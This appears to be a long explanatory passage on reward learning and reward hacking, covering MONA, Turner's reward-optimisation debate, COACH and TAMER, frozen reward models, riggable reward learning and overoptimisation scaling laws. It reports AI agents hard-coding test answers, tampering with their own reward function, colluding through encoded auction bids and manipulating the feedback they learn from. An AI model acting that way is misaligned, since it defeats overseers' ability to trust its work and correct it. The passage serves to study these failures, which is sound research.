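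The method depends on approval that does not use information about later outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from the rewritten application and used the result as approval for the rewrite. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen model detected the signal. The trained model still had a one-step horizon, but the approval now included information about later outcomes.

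### What MONA costs and leaves open

Training with MONA rules out any strategy whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a blunder during the game and recognised it as brilliant only afterwards, so an overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Because MONA can lose good strategies in this way, the researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and fix.

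It also does nothing about hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, for example, a model could write code that checks for the known test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Designers can limit both problems by making each step small enough to judge, but nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a very capable agent.

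Changing how far ahead the agent looks doesn't have a simple effect on safety or performance either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. They also report inconclusive results from a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents did try to coordinate, sometimes by encoding their price limits in their opening bids, but they always returned to ordinary bidding. MONA agents bid in the same way, so there was no hack for the method to prevent.

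*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small study by an independent researcher that has not been peer reviewed, is the only later test considered here. It re-examined the box-pushing grid. In the original team's released data, a neural network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases. A network trained with MONA and perfect approval never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent of cases. These figures confirm the published contrast but do not independently replicate it, because they come from the original data.

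Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval from a learned model, built from two simple classifiers that predicted intended and hacked behaviour. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. It therefore remains unclear whether a learned reward model can provide approval good enough for MONA.

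### Does a trained policy pursue reward?

These incentives show which behaviour would earn the most reward, but they don't establish that a trained agent has reward as its goal. Alex Turner disputed that inference in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent trained to fetch pizza would qualify if it preferred reward without pizza to eating pizza without reward.

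His argument concerns *policy-gradient* methods, a family that includes proximal policy optimisation. The simplest of them changes the policy's parameters θ after each attempt by

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and the return G sets how far the parameters move in that direction. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and has a single parameter, the log-odds of the first action. If it chooses the first action and receives a return of 1, an update with a step size of 1 raises the parameter from 0 to 0.5 and the probability of that action from 50 to 62 per cent. The return is not used after this update, and the policy does not need to store, predict or represent it.

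Turner therefore compares reward to a chisel that shapes the agent's computations. He considers it an empirical question whether the resulting agent values reward, pizza or something else. He was arguing against writers who treated reward-seeking as part of the definition of reinforcement learning.

The writer gwern has replied that a broad range of reinforcement learning methods do optimise reward directly, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. In 2023 Turner added a note to his essay limiting its argument to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of their environment. The two positions are compatible if the claim is about particular algorithms, but they differ on how much of reinforcement learning Turner's argument covers.

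A second reply cites the many language models that exploit flaws in their tests. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, answers in a later essay that this is evidence of *specification gaming*, where a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, rather than reward optimisation, where it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Hard-coding the answers to tests is specification gaming, and by the same standard so are the trivial tests in the MONA experiment. Ordinary policy-gradient updates could reinforce that habit without the model representing the reward.

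Both sides cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks and then gave them the chance to edit their own reward function. Heath cites the study as evidence that models can progress from flattery to tampering with their reward. Turner points out that the model changed the function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, which is what he would expect of a system that does not care about its reward. Tampering was thus possible but very rare in that setting. The count does not explain why the model behaved as it did in the other trials, and Turner grants that a system could choose actions for the sake of reward without tampering.

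A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. If a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may value reward for its own sake, but it may also be treating reward as a means to another goal, using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how people write about AI. Turner knows of no reliable test that tells these apart.

Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments. In 2022 he argued that reward-seeking was very unlikely to become an agent's main goal, because early in training the agent hasn't yet learned anything about reward. But a language model has already learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce any tendency to seek reward. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. He would consider himself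 wrong if standard training produced a system that interfered with its reward signal and chose reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks.

### Planning against a reward model and being shaped by one

Knowing the agent's design settles part of the dispute. Knox and Stone's grid robot plans every move using the approvals its reward model predicts, and if the trainer's feedback changes those predictions, the robot's behaviour changes within a few steps. Calling predicted reward the robot's target simply describes its program. The description fits the car in their first experiment less directly, because the car stores estimates of future reward, learned from the reward model, and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate.

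After training, a language model usually runs without its reward model, so deleting the reward model would not change its answers. If developers instead have the language model write several answers and use the reward model to pick the best, the combined system searches for high predicted reward, whatever goals the language model itself has learned.

Either design can produce repetitive behaviour. In the episodic corridor, a policy-gradient learner that happened to try pacing would receive a higher return for it, and the update would make pacing more likely. If the trainer's feedback later penalises pacing, a planner stops as soon as its reward model reflects the change, while a policy-gradient learner may keep pacing until further training changes its policy.

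MONA's short horizon prevents training from reinforcing a step because of the rewards that follow it, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might still carry out a multi-step hack for other reasons. They cite Richard Ngo's objection that a model trained myopically could learn to plan ahead on its own.

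## Experiments on later feedback

A trainer's disapproval can stop a planning robot from pacing, but more feedback doesn't always improve an agent. A learner can misinterpret a change in the trainer's standards, and feedback on the agent's current behaviour may not reveal errors that matter only once that behaviour changes.

### How faint praise can undo good behaviour

In the dog experiments, trainers praised correct steps less as the dog improved. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that professional animal trainers learn to do this on purpose. Professional trainers also learn to reward a mediocre action while it is an improvement and to punish it once the animal can do better. Tapering off praise saves effort, and the trainer never has to declare that training is over.

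TAMER cannot handle this strategy because it treats every label as a sample of a fixed quantity. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They pressed the reward button many times in quick succession to teach it to stay still in front of the ball, and TAMER added these presses up into a large label. Then they taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

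For example, suppose that with both objects in view, the predicted approval is 4 for staying and 3 for driving forward. If the trainer presses the button once, staying gets a label of 1. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for staying moves halfway to that label, from 4 to 2.5, so driving forward now has the higher prediction. If the designers also record silence as a label of 0, a satisfied trainer who stops pressing the button lowers the prediction further.

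### Feedback as an estimate of advantage

COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans") avoids this failure because it does not predict how much praise an action will get. It treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage over the agent's current policy π:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here Q^π(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then following π, and V^π(s) is the return from following π throughout. The optimal advantage A\* compares an action with the best policy and stays fixed, but A^π changes as the agent learns. Suppose three actions in some state lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10.

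| What the agent almost always does | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst action | +5 | +10 |
| Takes the middle action | 0 | +5 |
| Takes the best action | −5 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows the same tapering of praise, because the best action earns nothing extra once the agent has adopted it. The middle action deserves reward at first and punishment later.

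After each action, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

where f is the trainer's feedback and α the step size. Dividing the gradient by the probability gives ∇ log π(a | s), so this is the policy-gradient update from the previous section with the feedback f in place of the return G. Any positive f makes the action more likely, however small it is, and an f of zero changes nothing. If a COACH agent stays still with a probability of 73 per cent and its only parameter is the log-odds of staying, one press of +1 with a step size of 1 raises the probability to 78 per cent.

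MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum if the feedback averages Q^π(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) can be any number that doesn't depend on the action. Setting v(s) to V^π(s) gives the advantage. This freedom is useful because real ratings only partly resemble an advantage. If a trainer is equally dissatisfied with everything a dog does on a certain tile, every rating there shifts by the same amount, which on average doesn't affect the policy. But by the same reasoning, a trainer who praises steps in both directions along a path equally gives COACH no information about which way to go.

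The guarantee also assumes that the trainer knows the agent's policy. In practice she has to estimate it from the actions she sees.

### COACH in simulation and on a robot

To see how much depends on these assumptions, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning on an 8 by 5 grid. The start and the goal were at opposite ends of one edge, and the agent had to avoid the cells directly between them. A program generated three kinds of feedback. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times and cut off any episode at 1,000 steps.

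| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell, otherwise 0 | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor when feedback affected only the latest action |
| Action feedback: the same, plus +1 for an optimal action | Failed, because of loops with positive reward | Slightly the best | Did well |
| Advantage over the current policy | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still failed after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

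Each algorithm did well with the feedback it was built for. COACH also coped with action feedback, and it could learn from task reward once the researchers applied feedback to earlier actions as well, though more slowly than Q-learning. It was therefore the most robust of the three in this task. But the bottom row heavily favours COACH, because the program calculated the exact advantage from the agent's own policy, which no human trainer could do.

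The simulation doesn't reproduce the unlearning seen on the TurtleBot either. Its simplified TAMER adds a fraction of each label to the stored prediction, whereas ordinary TAMER moves the prediction towards the label. A small reward therefore can't lower a prediction in the simulation, so the failed runs must have failed for another reason.

In the robot study, the TurtleBot chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds, and a trainer used a game controller to give feedback of +1, −1 or +4. COACH applied each signal to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time, and gave less credit to older actions. For +1 and −1, the credit halved in less than half a second. For +4, it faded so slowly that an action from two minutes earlier still received about 70 per cent as much as the latest one.

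COACH learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. With the same image features, TAMER learned three of them: following the ball, keeping a set distance from it and hiding from it. It failed on the two that the trainer taught in stages. One was going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. After the trainer taught the cylinder half, TAMER had lost some of the ball half, and the robot drifted off course. For the other, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training, using the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and a final +4 to reinforce the whole approach. TAMER has no way to credit such a long history, so its failure there is weak evidence about whether advantage is the better reading of feedback.

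The trainer was one of the researchers and used the strategies that COACH was designed for. The study therefore shows that tapering praise can work on a physical robot, but it doesn't show how COACH would perform with a novice trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to deep reinforcement learning.

### Reward models frozen too early

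COACH has no reward model, so it has no stored predictions to go out of date. In systems with a reward model, the timing of feedback also matters because the agent's behaviour during training determines which situations people judge.

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, at a rate that fell as training went on. In one test they collected comparisons only at the beginning, so the reward model received no further feedback while the agent trained. On the video game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. These agents played extremely long rallies that kept repeating the same sequence of events.

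A plausible explanation is that a beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so early clips would contain many missed balls and few winning shots. A reward model could learn from them that missing is bad without learning that scoring is good. It would then rate returning the ball forever as highly as anything else the agent could do. Unlike pacing in the corridor, this loop wouldn't need rewards with a positive sum, because the model would give no extra reward for ending the rally. A few comparisons between a long rally and a winning shot would correct the error, but only someone who judges the later behaviour could supply them.

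The labels in this test came from the game's true score, not human judges, so mistaken judgements cannot explain the failure. The failure is good evidence that the choice of clips matters, but the test does not show how often human feedback would leave the same gap.

A reward model can still fail after it has received feedback throughout training. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three of their nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agents exploited errors in the frozen models and played badly. In the original runs, where people kept adding labels, an agent's score sometimes dropped for a while but usually recovered.

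McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) studied such *relearning failures* in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They found these failures in small grid-like tasks and in simulated robots. The severity depended on the reward model's design and the mix of behaviour in its training data. A well-behaved agent is therefore weak evidence that the reward model trained alongside it is accurate. The corrections may have covered the mistakes this agent was about to make, while a new agent explores in a different order and finds others.

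### Updating a reward model from its own scores

The same difficulty arises with language models when developers freeze the reward model before the reinforcement learning stage. They could collect new judgements and retrain it as the policy changes, but doing so at every step is too expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk with a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to keep apologising to get higher scores, until training collapsed.

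Their method, R2M, updates the reward model at every training step without any new human labels. It gives the reward model the policy's *hidden states*, the internal numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. These change as the policy changes, even for the same response. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and R2M treats the highest-scoring response as the winner of a comparison and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. It then trains a small part of the reward model on these artificial comparisons, with an extra term that spreads out the scores within each group.

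The researchers tested the method on small open models. The table gives the share of comparisons the trained policy won in dialogue (corrected for length) and in summarisation. All four rows use the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Reward model | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on preference data, then frozen | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer updated from the model's own scores | 31.0% | 66.9% |
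| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

On summaries, updating only the reward model's scoring layer did worse than leaving the reward model unchanged. R2M's gains depended on the hidden states. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the dialogue result fell to 25.4 per cent. In the dialogue experiment with the larger policy model, R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 72.3 to 78.6 per cent.

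It is less clear that R2M could correct a fault like the apology one. If a reward model overrates apologies, it may pick an apologetic response as the winner and then be trained on that mistake. Huang and colleagues find that hidden states differ between responses that exploit the reward model and normal ones. The average similarity was 0.45 across the two groups, compared with 0.67 among exploiting responses and 0.75 among normal ones. But this difference doesn't indicate which group people would prefer. The win rates measure overall quality, so they don't show whether the method removes a particular error or mainly helps in other ways.

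### Asking before the agent acts

In all these experiments, a person can object only after an agent has done something wrong. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method, ReQueST, that asks for feedback earlier. ReQueST first learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour, such as random movements. It uses this model to generate short sequences of behaviour and asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It then trains several reward models together on the labels. An agent plans with the learned reward only once the person is satisfied with the reward models' predictions.

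ReQueST searches for four kinds of hypothetical behaviour:

- behaviour on which the reward models disagree most
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, in case the prediction is wrong
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe states
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled before

The search can also penalise sequences that are unlikely under the environment model. A strong penalty keeps the questions realistic, but a weak one allows more informative questions that a person may struggle to understand.

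In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region in a square and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left corner, near the goal, during training, but in the upper right, near the trap, in the final test. The initial examples showed neutral positions on the way to the goal and good ones inside it. The reward models extrapolated from these and predicted high reward for continuing up and to the right, past the goal. ReQueST's first high-reward questions were about the far upper right corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

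Two other methods collected labels only from positions that an agent reached in the training environment. In one of them, the agent followed the current reward model, much as in Christiano and colleagues' work. Neither method's reward model learned about the trap. In the final test, their agents never completed the task and ended up in the trap 75 per cent of the time, while the ReQueST agent never entered it. Feedback on current behaviour therefore doesn't protect an agent that later starts somewhere else.

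Reddy and colleagues designed this task to favour their method, as they acknowledge. In tests from the agent's usual starting point, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives. The researchers also gave it the rules of movement and let it query any position directly, advantages that a real system would lack. In a harder car-racing game, where the method had to learn its environment model from images, unconstrained searches produced sequences that people could not have understood, so the researchers had to restrict the search to sequences that were possible under the model.

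All the users were simulated and always gave the correct label. The experiments don't show that every kind of question is needed. In the navigation task, leaving out the high-reward questions did not reduce accuracy, although these are meant to catch exploitable errors. In car racing, leaving out the low-reward questions had the worst effect, because unsafe states were otherwise rare in the data. Collecting the recorded behaviour can be dangerous if the agent explores at random, though developers could use safe demonstrations by an expert instead.

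### When the agent can influence what it learns

Later feedback can correct an agent only if the agent doesn't control what the feedback will be. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. Its example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. The banker goal is worth 10 points and the doctor goal 1, because it is easier to do well as a banker. The child loses 1 point for asking the mother.

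| Choice | Score by the banker goal | Score by the doctor goal | Goal the child adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor |

A child who wants the highest score by whichever goal it ends up with asks the mother, because it then scores 9 points instead of 1. Asking the father would score one point more by either goal, but the child gives up that point to be judged by an easier standard.

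Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would rule this out. A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function R, given the full history h of the agent's actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the facts about the environment μ determine these probabilities, and the agent's history serves only as evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments μ

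If the parents are certain to agree, for example, asking either one only reveals which career is right. A process has the weaker property of being *unriggable* if, at every point in its history, the agent cannot change the reward function it expects to learn, on average, by choosing a different policy. The child's process is riggable because asking the mother always leads to the banker goal and asking the father never does.

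Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so swapping does not change the average reward function. The program will still swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

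The main result is a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, and so the same best behaviour. The equivalent process may use strange reward functions, so the result doesn't guarantee that the agent does what people want. The paper also proves that every riggable process is close to the child's predicament, in that some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy choose a course that is certain to be worse according to every one of those functions.

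A small grid experiment shows how this could stop later feedback from working. The agent could collect money, worth 10 points to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor, and it lost 0.1 points for each step. Until it asked a parent, it gave each career a probability of one half. When both parents would certainly say doctor, the agent learned to go straight for the money without asking, expecting 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points. Under the doctor's reward, it scored −0.1, while an agent that already took the parents' answer into account scored 0.9.

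The agent has this incentive because its plans account for future changes to its reward function. Knox and Stone's grid robot plans as if its current reward model were permanent, so it lacks this reason to avoid its trainer, but it can still exploit the model's errors.

Armstrong and colleagues propose removing the incentive by having the agent learn the reward function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but the note gives it no information about what the person would have written. In the grid experiment, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted whether or not the agent asked her.

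The remedy requires designers to specify in advance what counts as an answer and which default to use. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Yet developers may need to change it mid-run if they discover that it was wrong.

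## Experiments on what neural reward models learn from feedback

A developer can correct a reward model only after discovering that it is wrong, and a model with serious faults can still have a low average error. For example, a neural network can predict people's ratings almost perfectly from a feature that merely accompanied what they liked. This may do no visible harm until a policy learns to produce that feature without the thing people wanted.

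### A feature that accompanied success

Suppose a linear reward model has two inputs. The first, x, measures how well a robot did its task on a scale from 0 to 1, and is all the trainer cares about. The second, z, measures something irrelevant, such as joint speed, but always equals x in the training data. Every training step then changes both weights by the same amount, so a model that starts from zero learns to predict 0.5x + 0.5z. This fits every rating, including new ratings of similar behaviour. But a robot that achieves nothing and spins the joint until z = 10 gets a predicted reward of 5, compared with 1 for a perfect performance.

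Ratings of behaviour in which x and z differ would reduce this error but might not remove it, and even a small weight on a feature is dangerous if the policy can push that feature far enough. For example, with weights of 0.98 on x and 0.02 on z, the model would still rank nearly all ordinary behaviour correctly, but a robot that could raise z to 100 would earn a reward of 2 for doing so.

Relying on such a feature is called *causal confusion*. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call the result *reward misidentification*, where a learned reward has low test error but leads to poor behaviour when an agent maximises it.

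A policy can make a similar mistake even when the reward is right. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin. Correcting the reward model would not help, because the reward was already correct.

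### Robots that scored well and failed

Tien and colleagues trained reward models for three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. A program generated the preferences from each task's true reward, so the feedback was perfectly consistent. The behaviours it compared came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in.

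Each reward model received 52,326 comparisons. The researchers then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, the learned reward averaged 45.0 for the failing agents and 3.4 for the successful ones. The failing agents were doing what the reward model rewarded, so weak optimisation does not explain the failures.

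The Reacher agents folded the arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, the joints had tended to move slightly faster in good performances, and the reward model had put a small positive weight on speed. Spinning raised the speed far beyond anything in those data. The same model had correctly ranked a folded, motionless arm below one that reached the target, so a developer who checked its rankings would have had little reason to worry.

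In Feeding, the reward model misrepresented a feature that mattered, the distance between spoon and mouth. Nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned to use the signed distance instead of the absolute distance. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the absolute distance starts to grow again, but the signed distance keeps changing in the same direction. The robot therefore earned more reward by moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

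Removing irrelevant inputs improved performance in Reacher, where the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement. The improvement was almost proportional to the number of other inputs, such as joint speeds, that the researchers removed. Doing the same in Feeding made no clear difference, because the model still needed the distance input that it misinterpreted.

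In a separate test on Feeding, removing information about the food from the reward model's input cut agents' success rate from 97.3 per cent to 4.0 per cent. The agents still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food themselves, so only the reward model needed this information.

Mistakes in the preferences also made behaviour worse, often without lowering test accuracy. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5 per cent that had learned from fewer comparisons. For Itch Scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

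Tien and colleagues also tried penalising agents for straying from the behaviour in the training data. Performance fell further, which they attribute to the penalty giving agents something else to exploit. However, they had collected all the main comparisons in advance, and a few comparisons between a spinning arm and a reaching arm might have corrected the Reacher model. The experiment is strong evidence that high test accuracy doesn't make a frozen reward model safe to maximise, but it is weaker evidence about reward models that people keep correcting.

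### What a reward model picks up from human comparisons

No formula gives the true reward for human comparisons of text, so in *SEAL* (2024), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues at Harvard and OpenAI studied which features of a text go with a high reward-model score. They used 160,800 pairs of dialogues published by Anthropic, in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful response. They compared two versions of an open reward model, one trained only on other data and one trained on these pairs as well.

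GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, labelled each dialogue for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were *target features*, which the dataset's designers wanted a model to learn. The other 17, including eloquence and positive tone, were *spoiler features*, which a model might learn by accident. Revel and colleagues used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score, holding the prompt and the other features constant.

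Before training on the pairs, the model scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones. Afterwards it scored them 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model therefore learned much of what its designers intended from human feedback, which also weakened one spoiler feature without removing it. A bonus for eloquence isn't necessarily an error, because people may prefer eloquent answers. Rewriting texts is a more direct test because it changes the wording deliberately. When the researchers had texts rewritten in a more positive tone, the model's scores often moved further from the human choices.

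After training, the model still scored the rejected response higher in 26 per cent of pairs, down from 43 per cent before. In 8 per cent of pairs, it was right before this training and wrong afterwards. Problems with the labels explain some of these errors. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86 per cent of the pairs that the model ranked correctly both before and after training, but in only 34 per cent of those it ranked wrongly both times. Many of the pairs it ranked wrongly both times may have been ambiguous, or the person may have chosen carelessly, although two language models can also share a mistake.

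### Reading the features inside

Revel and colleagues had to decide in advance which features to look for. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post by Logan Riggs, instead used sparse autoencoders to find features in a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on the same Anthropic data. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a long list, here 32,000 for each layer examined. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name. A researcher can delete one feature and measure how the score changes.

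Some of the features were ones a designer would want, such as staying on topic and using correct grammar, but others were crude. Adding an irrelevant "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the score, and conceding that the user was right and the assistant wrong raised it a good deal. Web addresses lowered the score so much that an answer with a made-up address scored below an unrelated fact about Paris.

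A reader of the post counted how often such text occurred in the training comparisons. Web addresses appeared only in the rejected response in 940 cases and only in the preferred one in 199, so a model that penalised web addresses would be right in about 83 per cent of those cases. For "I don't know", which also lowered the score, the counts were 230 and 165, so penalising the phrase would be right in only 58 per cent.

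These experiments change the model's inputs or internal features and observe the effect, so they show causes, whereas a regression shows only associations. But they cover few cases, since Riggs examined the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences and tested short prompts. Deleting the features he found rarely accounted for the whole change in score, and features for famous names and film titles did not work as expected in new prompts. The reader who made the counts suggested that the model might score realistic responses more sensibly than these artificial ones. Riggs called the model "pretty bad", so its faults may not be typical of better models.

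### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in language models at OpenAI. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised responses for the proxy score and recorded the gold score.

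They tried two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the first formula, α sets how fast quality rises at the start, and β sets how much the proxy's errors reduce it later. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. In the second formula, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

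Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. Sampling n responses gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 10 yields a gain of 0.90 and the best of 1,000 a gain of 1.25. With a million samples, the gain falls to 1.02, even though the proxy score is still rising. Best-of-n sampling can only choose among responses the starting policy already produces, so its gain declines slowly. Reinforcement learning can move much further from that policy, because each update builds on the last.

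Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely did better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same distance. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

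Random error in the proxy would not by itself make the gold score fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread, each extra point of proxy score still brings half a point of gold score on average. Since the gold score did fall, the proxy's errors must have been worse among the responses that optimisation favoured. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches the related conclusion, through mathematical analysis, that errors among the best responses matter most and can remain hidden while the policy is close to its starting point.

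Later work found the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested direct preference optimisation and related methods, with GPT-4 judging the responses. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

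### How much comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their argument treats the quality of responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses and says nothing about the quality of any others. On average, the best of N draws lies no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so the number of comparisons limits how much a policy can gain. The permitted KL divergence K sets another limit, σ√(2K). Together they give

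gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula implies that a developer should increase K only as fast as the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Doubling K would require squaring that number, for example from a thousand comparisons to a million. The formula gives the most a policy could gain, but it doesn't predict how far quality falls if a developer sets K too high.

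To test the rule, the MIT researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score rose roughly with √(log M), and this curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when the labels contained no noise. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for very slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), the 500-fold increase in comparisons would have raised it by only about 40 per cent.

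Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, rather than training a policy. Like Gao and colleagues, they used artificial preferences. Over-optimisation is well established when a model supplies the preferences instead of people, but developers can't use these curves to find where quality would peak by human judgement. Ensembles of reward models and pessimistic scoring may shift that peak.

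### Training on users' approval

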